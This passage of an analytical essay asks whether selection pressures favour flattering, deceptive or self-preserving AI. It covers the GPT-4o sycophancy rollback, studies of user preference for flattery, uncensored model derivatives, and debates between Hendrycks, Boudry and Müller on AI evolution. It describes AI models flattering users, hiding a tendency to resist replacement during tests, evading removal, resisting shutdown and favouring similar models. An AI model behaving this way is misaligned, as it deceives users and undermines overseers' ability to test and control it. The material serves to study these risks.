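Real people also compared product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training, and they preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The simulated audience was therefore a fair guide to human taste in that task. But no customers chose between models in this study, and no model left more descendants than another. The study is evidence about what developers may produce if they train on approval, but it doesn't show whether the resulting models would displace more honest ones.

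### Judges that choose the training data

A model can also choose the answers that its successor trains on, without any human audience. In a five-week project, a researcher tested this with two small models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, after fine-tuning them to prefer risky gambles or to describe their own coding habits as insecure. In each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt, a judge kept two, and the model trained on those. The researcher tested the model on new prompts before starting the next round.

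Two measurements, spread and agreement, predicted most of what happened. Spread is the standard deviation of the answers' scores on a trait such as riskiness. Agreement is the correlation between those scores and the judge's preferences. Their product estimates how far the average score of the chosen answers will differ from the average of all six. If the spread is 0.3 and the agreement is 0.5, the chosen answers should score about 0.15 higher on average. This product is a form of the selection term in the Price equation, applied to answers instead of models.

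Using only measurements from the first round, the researcher predicted where a run would end on a scale from 0 to 1 with an average error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 for assuming no change. When a model's answers had become nearly identical, the judge had nothing to choose between and the trait stopped changing. Adding answers from the original model restored the variety, and the trait began changing again. In another run, the trait had risen almost to the top of the scale but fell after the researcher switched to a judge that always preferred the safer answer. The researcher tried each of these changes only once. Agreement also drifted as the answers changed, and in one set of runs that differed only by chance, some went up and others down.

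A judge can make a trait more common without having any view about it. If a judge prefers detailed answers, and the detailed answers in the pool also happen to be riskier, the judge's preferences correlate with risk and the model becomes more likely to gamble.

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, studies selection in whole populations, using a numerical simulation rather than real models. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a true value to the world and an alignment signal, which is how good it looks on a test. A belief is deceptive if it does harm but looks good on the test. Models with better test results are more likely to become parents.

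If both numbers follow normal distributions centred on zero with a correlation of ρ, the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

The share of beliefs that are harmful but look good on the test is 25% when the test is unrelated to true value, 10% when the correlation between them (ρ) is 0.8, and zero when the test is perfect. In simulations with a useless test, this share ended at 34.7%, because selection removed beliefs that looked bad and half of those that looked good were harmful.

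Eicher then drew the beliefs from three groups, one benign, one roughly neutral and one deceptive. The benign and deceptive groups looked equally good on the test. When the deceptive group supplied 10% of the beliefs, 31.8% of the surviving beliefs were deceptive. Part of this increase arises because the final figure counts any harmful belief that looks good, including some from the neutral group. Random changes between generations made matters slightly worse. Under strong selection, they raised the average test result from 0.70 to 0.96, while the average true value stayed a little below zero.

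Eicher also tried several remedies. Steadily improving the test's correlation with true value reduced deception but also lowered test results. On its own, replacing questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value. Combining both remedies with random changes reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 percentage points and raised true value without lowering test results. Eicher did not test the remedies in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary.

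These results depend on the assumption that a belief's true value has no effect on whether a model reproduces, except through the test. Harris's result about deceptive AIs has a similar weakness. Outside the simulation, people can notice that a model is doing harm and withdraw it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the GPT-4o update that the company rolled back in April 2025 made the model so flattering. The company trains its models with several reward signals, which rate answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company had admitted in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,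 that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before the release, OpenAI had chosen this version over others. Drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that engineers made many versions of the update and used intelligence and safety tests to reduce them to a handful. OpenAI then ran A/B tests, which give different versions to separate groups of users and compare the results. A version the company called HH performed best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day.

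The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to praise users and keep them talking. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery at the time, and released HH anyway because the other results were good. The rollout finished on 25 April, and users immediately complained about the flattery. When one jokingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

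This is unusually direct evidence of selection on behaviour, because the company tested several versions of a model against each other and released the one users responded to best. It isn't a clean test of flattery, since the update also changed the model's memory and used fresher data. HH also shows that flattery can help a model in one round of selection and hurt it in the next, since its manner won it the A/B test and later got it withdrawn.

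The version that replaced it, called GG, was flattering too. It was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman wrote had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG, along with its flattery, because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

*A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, an essay prompted by the incident, compares such tests to evolution. If a company releases only the updates that bring users back more often, ChatGPT and similar products will accumulate whatever behaviour does that, helpful or not. For example, a model might come to avoid saying "I don't know" because users who see that answer might try a rival. The essay adds that each test provides very little information, a single yes or no per update, and that such selection has probably not shaped models much so far. HH supports that view, because training on users'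 ratings probably produced most of the flattery, and the A/B test then failed to screen it out.

OpenAI later reduced flattery on purpose. According to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o*, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers less than 6% of the time, down from 14.5%. But competition still gave the company a reason to care how often people came back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI also began letting customers choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid" or "friendly", which gives them some of the choice among dispositions.

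### Whether people prefer flattering models

Researchers can isolate the effect of flattery by giving the same model different instructions. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, which had instructions to treat the actions of half of them as justified. That half rated its answers 9% better than the others did, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Another experiment, which used written scenarios with 804 people, found the same 9% and 13% differences.

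However, the comparison model had instructions to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. People may have disliked being told they were wrong, so the experiment doesn't show that they prefer flattery to a balanced answer.

In one study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people had a short conversation with each of three unlabelled models. One flattered them, one challenged them, and one presented several points of view without taking sides. When asked which model they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging model were more likely to say that it gave objective advice.

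Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study in which 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with one assigned model every other day or used no model. Those with the flattering model felt more understood from the beginning, and the feeling grew. Compared with people who used the neutral model, they became more inclined to take personal problems to the AI, though they still slightly preferred friends and family. They were also a little less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70. Because the researchers set the schedule, the study can't show whether people would have chosen to keep using the flattering model longer.

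The experiments measured stated preferences and intentions, while OpenAI's A/B test measured whether users returned to the product. Together they are good evidence that flattery brings people back in the short term, at least when they want personal advice. The effect may differ for other uses, such as when a programmer is praised for broken code.

Public opinion about flattery is more divided. In the online discussions covered by *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), 9.5% expressed serious concern about ChatGPT's flattery and 10.0% were positive about it or related behaviour. This may be because people enjoy mild flattery without noticing it and object once it becomes obvious. Cheng and colleagues found that people who talked to the flattering model described it as objective about as often as those who talked to the critical one.

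Friendliness has less effect than agreement. In the written scenarios, Cheng and colleagues gave some people advice in the tone of a close friend and others the same advice in a more machine-like tone. Tone did not affect how right people thought they were, and it had modest effects on how they saw the model. Flattery increased their intention to return by a smaller amount when the tone was already friendly.

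Style also affects public rankings of models. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In 2024 Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, who worked on the site, published rankings that adjusted for style. In simplified form, their method estimates the probability that model A beats model B as

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + g × d))

where a and b are the strengths of the two models, d is the difference in a feature such as length, and g is that feature's effect on votes. If the models are equally strong and g × d is 0.25, the favoured style wins 56% of the time. Length had the largest effect of the features they examined, and some models moved several places after the adjustment. A long answer costs the visitors nothing, whereas customers who pay by the token have a reason to prefer short ones. A disposition that helps a model climb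 the rankings could therefore cost it paying customers.

### Derivatives that refuse less

Developers train most chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. Anyone who downloads the weights can alter them to make the model refuse less, and thousands of people have published the results. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, examined 8,608 repositories of these altered models and tested 20 representative models on unsafe requests. The altered models complied with 74.1% of the requests, while unmodified ones complied with 19.2%. The most active 5% of uploaders published 60% of the altered models.

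Other counts vary with the definition and search method. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, about 1.7%. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports 3,471 original repositories and 8,164 redistributions of other people's models. According to WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, the number of models altered by one popular method grew from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000 in May 2026. Hugging Face also grew in that time, so their share of its models rose by less than tenfold.

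The models are popular enough to have real users. Those in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* averaged 15,461 downloads, compared with fewer than 200 for most models on Hugging Face. A few very popular models could be inflating this average, and about a ninth of the downloads were of Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that nobody had edited to refuse less. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* found some of the others in use in applications that generate malware and sexual content.

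There are more than two redistributions for every original, so many of these models can also stay available after Hugging Face or their creators remove the first copy.

These numbers show demand for models that refuse less, but not that lower refusal makes a model more likely to leave descendants. People alter the models deliberately, and such directed variation counts as transmission, not selection. A model that refuses a lot may even gain descendants as a result, because people make altered copies that refuse less. To test whether selection then favours the altered copies, researchers would have to compare their downloads and further derivatives with those of ordinary fine-tunes of the same parent from similarly prominent uploaders, and none of the four counts includes that comparison.

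### Dispositions that raise copying or continued use

The best evidence that a disposition raises continued use is for flattery, though it covers days or weeks rather than years. The evidence for a warm manner is weaker. Protests by users attached to GPT-4o helped keep it in ChatGPT for another six months, but that is only one model, and its defenders had other reasons too. OpenAI also withdrew HH for excessive flattery, so flattery probably stops helping a model beyond some level.

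Only Pilgrim and colleagues have directly shown that a disposition increases copying. Careful working helped prompts spread when errors cost money, and brevity helped when tokens cost money. No comparable result exists for the weights of commercial or open models. Lower refusal is the disposition most likely to have this effect on weights, because so many people make, download and republish altered models. Training on users' ratings might spread flattery to new models, but developers introduce that change, and it doesn't mean they copy flattering models more often.

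There is no good evidence that honesty affects a model's persistence or replication. Nobody has measured whether customers stay longer with truthful models or whether developers build more new models from them. El and Zou found that training for approval usually made models somewhat less truthful, but the falsehoods can explain only a small part of the sales gains. The deceptive beliefs in Eicher's simulation spread because the simulation gave them good test results. There is also no good evidence on whether frequent refusals drive users away, although developers could find out with the same kind of A/B test that favoured HH.

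## Whether selection will favour self-preserving AI

None of these experiments tested whether selection favours models that resist being switched off or replaced. The argument that it will comes mainly from evolutionary theory. In the best-known version, from 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition between companies and between armed forces will probably produce selfish AI systems, even if nobody sets out to build them.

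Hendrycks calls an AI "selfish" if its behaviour helps to spread its own information, often at the expense of others, regardless of the AI's intentions. An AI that takes over somebody's job can be selfish in this way. A selfish AI doesn't always preserve itself. A worker bee that dies defending its hive protects relatives that carry the same genes, and Hendrycks accepts that an AI might sacrifice itself for similar AIs. So even if competition produces selfish AI, it may not produce AI that resists shutdown.

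### From competition to selfishness

Hendrycks's argument has five main steps. People can do all the copying in the first four.

| Step | Reasoning | Who has to do the copying |
|---|---|---|
| Selection applies | AI systems vary, resemble earlier systems and spread at different rates | People are enough |
| Competition hands power to AI | Organisations that delegate more decisions beat their rivals, and they relax their checks when nothing goes wrong for months | People are enough |
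| Selfish traits help | An agent that only avoids getting caught has more options than one that never breaks the law, and a system that is hard to remove stays in use | People are enough |
| People fail to weed out those traits | AI can behave well only during tests, businesses come to depend on it, and rivals may build selfish systems anyway | People are enough, if some systems can hide their behaviour |
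| Selection continues without people | AI systems design and launch their successors, so human wishes matter less and less | AI systems must copy themselves or choose their successors |

The claim about the speed of evolution also depends on the last step. Hendrycks expects that millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime, but that can't happen while people do the copying. The longest lines of fine-tunes that Laufer and colleagues found on Hugging Face were nearly forty generations long.

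The third step is the most doubtful of the four that need only human copying. An agent willing to break the law has all the options of a law-abiding one and more, but the company using it may have to pay the fines. The extra options help the agent spread only if the people choosing it want them or don't notice them.

Hendrycks also considers whether AI might evolve to cooperate with people, as many animals evolved to help their relatives and others that will return the favour. He thinks neither mechanism would protect people, because AI systems resemble each other more than they resemble humans and would eventually have little to gain from human help. But as long as people decide which models to run, they have a great deal to offer a model, so this part of the argument also belongs to the last step.

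### Breeding for docility

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), reply that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. The first is broad and requires only that a process meet Lewontin's conditions, which AI development does, but so does dog breeding. The second is narrower, and Hendrycks relies on it for his predictions: blind selection, in which nobody chooses which variants reproduce.

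Boudry and Friederich separate the two using a scale from Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), which treats evolution as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. These include how accurately offspring inherit traits, whether small changes in design bring small changes in fitness, and how far success depends on an individual's own features. In a typical Darwinian population, individuals inherit from a few parents, most changes are small, and many are accidental.

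AI lineages differ from this in several ways. Developers borrow methods from rival companies, so traits pass between lineages as well as down them. Engineers can also redesign a model in one large step, with some idea of what the change will do. Boudry and Friederich consider the most important difference to be that intelligent people decide which variants to keep.

That last difference supports most of their conclusion. Dogs are fairly typical Darwinian populations in that they inherit from two parents and change gradually, yet many breeds are docile because breeders wanted docile dogs. We can infer little about whether a lineage will become selfish from its position on the rest of the scale.

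Boudry and Friederich count a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Owners often kill dogs that attack people, or at least don't breed from them, so a docile dog is more likely to have puppies. Language models may be in a similar position to dogs. GPT-5 exists because OpenAI decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 competed and reproduced in the wild, and OpenAI had good reasons to reject a version that wouldn't follow instructions.

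Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. The domestication argument supports only the claim that the result depends on what the breeders want and how well they can recognise it.

A model that understood how its developers were choosing might hide its selfishness from them. Boudry and Friederich consider this objection close to circular, because a model would already have to be selfish to have a motive for hiding it. But selection never explains where a variant first comes from, and a slight tendency could arise by accident in training. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidate models tend to resist replacement, and that 5 of those hide the tendency during tests. If the developer rejects the 5 that show it, the share of models with the tendency falls from 10% to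 about 5%, but repeating the test won't remove the rest because they all hide it.

The tendency would become more common after that only if the hidden cases had some other advantage. Boudry and Friederich add that a Darwinian account requires selfishness to build up over many generations without developers ever managing to select against it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect this. They accept that deceptive AI could cause a catastrophe by means other than natural selection.

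Boudry and Friederich also doubt that market competition must make technology more dangerous. Airlines compete partly on safety, and the legal settlements that followed the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. They admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has many more uses and engineers understand it less well. Its faults are also harder for customers to notice than a plane crash. Cheng and colleagues found that people can mistake an AI's flattery for objectivity.

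Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be likely to evolve drives for survival and dominance if they "went feral" (reproduced without human supervision) and competed for computing power over many generations. These drives would put people in grave danger.

### The exchange in PNAS

In *Evolvable AI*, published in the journal PNAS in April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish two settings for AI evolution. In a breeder setting, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem setting, selection arises from an open environment without anyone imposing it.

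Researchers have studied small ecosystems inside closed computer systems. In one called Tierra, pieces of code copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), an essay responding to the paper, Boudry notes that such experiments have produced parasites, parasites of those parasites, and deception.

The breeder setting is much the same as domestication, but Müller and colleagues think the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they argue that breeders selected animals and plants for traits that don't affect human control. Producing more milk doesn't help a cow escape, for example. Developers, however, select AI for cognitive ability, which could help it deceive people and escape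 their control.

This overlooks dogs, which people bred for docility itself. Boudry also points out that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. That is good evidence that skill doesn't automatically bring a tendency to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves, while a model that writes and runs code would have many more ways to act on such a tendency if it ever acquired one.

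The other main argument from Müller and colleagues is that imperfect control selects for the ability to evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose that 100,000 AI agents are copying themselves on the internet, and 0.1% of them belong to a variant that is harder to remove. Each clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary agents but only 90% of the variant. If the survivors multiply back to 100,000 each time, the variant's share rises to about 1% after one clean-up, 9% after two and 50% after three.

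Selection will favour self-preserving AI only if the models that survive removal keep multiplying and pass on the ability to evade it. When a company withdraws a commercial model, the remaining models don't multiply to fill the gap, because the company decides what to build next and can start again from a model it trusts.

The two sides also disagree about open-weight models. Müller and colleagues say that many users, hobbyists and rivals shape which copies spread, which makes the process more like ecology than breeding. Boudry replies that breeding has historically involved thousands of breeders, each with their own tastes, and that this variety makes it less likely that one selfish type will take over. Boudry is right that this is not blind selection, but a developer that releases its weights gives up control over their reproduction, and one careless or malicious breeder is enough to produce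 a dangerous model. Thousands of people have published versions that refuse fewer requests, and they did not need the original developers' agreement.

Müller and colleagues also argue that some research is moving towards the ecosystem setting. Their most advanced example, the Darwin Gödel Machine, repeatedly picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version and tests the result. This automates variation, but Boudry correctly objects that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents the system picks.

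A shorter version of Boudry's criticism, published in PNAS, described AI as domesticated rather than feral. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026), published alongside it, argues that breeding can go wrong even under human control. Developers will increasingly have to judge complex systems by testing their outward behaviour, and these tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. If a model fails catastrophically once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has only a 1% chance of catching it, but the model would fail about a thousand times in a billion tasks.

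Müller and colleagues also cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions. They concede that this ability is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but argue that it makes uncontrolled evolution possible. They acknowledge that experts disagree about how great the threat is. Because the worst outcome would be the collapse of human society, they want regulation before the danger is certain.

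Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), answers that precaution can also do harm, such as the deaths from air pollution that followed when countries avoided nuclear power. He accepts that judging AI by its behaviour carries some risk, but says that breeders did the same with animals for thousands of years without understanding genetics. However, a developer who misjudges a model exposes every user to the same fault, whereas a breeder who misjudges a puppy ends up with one dangerous dog.

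Boudry also claims that a deceptive model has nothing at stake once it is deployed, because its future copying doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. This is too strong. OpenAI's choice of the flattering GPT-4o update shows that a model's effect on users can influence which version a company releases, even if the model is unaware of this.

By the end of the exchange, the two sides mainly disagreed about how close the danger is. Boudry endorsed a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and had already written that some will probably escape or be released eventually. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and security software, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, but admits that humans are a less reassuring precedent because they drove several species of large animals to extinction. The biologist Rob Brooks writes in *The evolution of AI*, a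 summary for Open Forum, that Müller and colleagues in turn consider catastrophe less likely if people keep the kind of control over AI that breeders have.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings until it is measurable. They propose checking five things: whether a system can start new copies of itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist in later versions, whether those can change, whether anything selects among the variants, and whether the system can reach outside resources such as cloud servers. They would also require developers of powerful agents to keep lineage records and not let the agents rent servers or deploy themselves without supervision.

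Most of these proposals are yes-or-no rules, although Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds. The growth factor could supply a number for such a threshold. If an agent has a 60% chance of still running after a week without human help and starts an average of 0.3 new copies of itself in that time, the growth factor is 0.9. At that rate, 100 agents would dwindle to about 35 in ten weeks. With 0.5 new copies, the growth factor is 1.1, and their number would grow. Evaluators could estimate the survival chance and the copying rate in a closed test environment, though the results might not hold on the open internet.

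### What a drive to survive would add

Drexler stresses in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) that animals must stay alive to reproduce, so evolution made self-preservation basic to their minds. However, a developer can copy or fine-tune a model's weights years after anyone last ran it. A running copy that accepts being switched off therefore doesn't reduce its lineage's chances of continuing, as long as the weights are safe and people still want the model.

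If people copy a model because it is useful, a drive to survive does not make them copy it more, and could easily make them copy it less, since developers have little reason to build on a model that resists instructions. Suppose resistance to replacement raises a model's chance of staying in use by 0.05 per period but deters a fifth of the developers who would have built on it. The growth factor of the long-lasting type A from the earlier arithmetic then rises from 1.10 to 1.11, while that of type B, which depends on leaving many descendants, falls from 1.10 to 0.97.

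A drive to survive could still spread if it accompanies a useful trait. Customers want agents that finish long tasks despite obstacles, and training for that might also produce agents that treat a shutdown as another obstacle. In Sober's terms, this would be selection for finishing tasks and selection of resistance to shutdown. The trade-off between usefulness and controllability that Müller and colleagues describe could arise this way. Developers could check by testing whether, among equally capable agents, the more persistent ones are also harder to stop.

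A model benefits when its users refuse to give it up, even if it has no drives of its own. The embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is hard to replace, so it fits Hendrycks's example of an AI that survives because it is inconvenient to remove, but it can't try to do anything, including seek power.

Behaviour that makes people reluctant to leave could help a chat model stay in use, as it did for GPT-4o for a while. If a company repeatedly kept whichever version brought back the most users, it might select a model that discouraged them from trying rivals. Such a model would act in a self-preserving way without understanding why. This is the most plausible route to self-preserving behaviour while people choose which models to keep, because companies would only have to measure retention and overlook how a model achieves it.

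Keeping one model in use doesn't spread its behaviour to new models. Developers have to copy the behaviour or train it into a successor, and they can work against it, as OpenAI did with emotional reliance.

Resistance to retraining, by contrast, affects how faithfully a trait passes to descendants. If 30% of type B's descendants lose a trait, its growth factor is 0.83. If a version of the trait is harder to train away and only 10% lose it, the growth factor is 1.01, so that version spreads while the other dwindles. Any habit that survives fine-tuning has this advantage, even if the model has no goal of keeping it, as long as the habit doesn't discourage people from making descendants.

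### When AI systems do the choosing

AI models already filter training data and judge other models' answers. Boudry and Friederich argue that even if AI systems directed their own evolution, selection would not be blind, since intelligent systems would plan it. That is true, but the comparison with domestication is reassuring only because human breeders choose traits that suit humans. An AI that selects its successors with great foresight may prefer different traits.

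The main danger in that case is a model that favours others like itself. Imagine a population in which each AI picks two existing models at random and copies one of them. Models with a certain trait choose another carrier whenever they can, while the rest choose at random. If p is the share of carriers, their share in the next round is

p + p²(1 − p)

If 10% of models carry the trait, one round of selection raises their share only to 10.9%, because carriers seldom meet one another. If 50% carry it, their share rises to 62.5%, and after two more rounds to about 91%. A trait that makes models favour other carriers therefore spreads very slowly when it is rare and quickly when it is common. A company that uses a single model for all its filtering and judging starts at the dangerous end of this range.

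A judge that rewards its own writing style would spread that style in the same way, so the trait in this example doesn't have to be a wish to survive. But if AI systems also decided which models to keep running, a tendency to protect similar models could make those models more likely to stay in use and give them more descendants. Harris's result about deceptive AIs would also matter here if models could influence one another's evaluations. People could interrupt the process by using unrelated models as judges, or by making the final choice themselves with tests the models didn't help design.

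Self-preservation would matter most if AI systems obtained their own computing power and nobody kept backups for them. An agent that was deleted before it made a copy would then leave no descendants, like an animal that died before breeding. Such agents still wouldn't necessarily evolve to protect themselves, because a lineage could also succeed by copying itself so quickly that losing most of its members hardly mattered. Selection would favour durable agents more strongly when copying was slow, expensive or prone to error.
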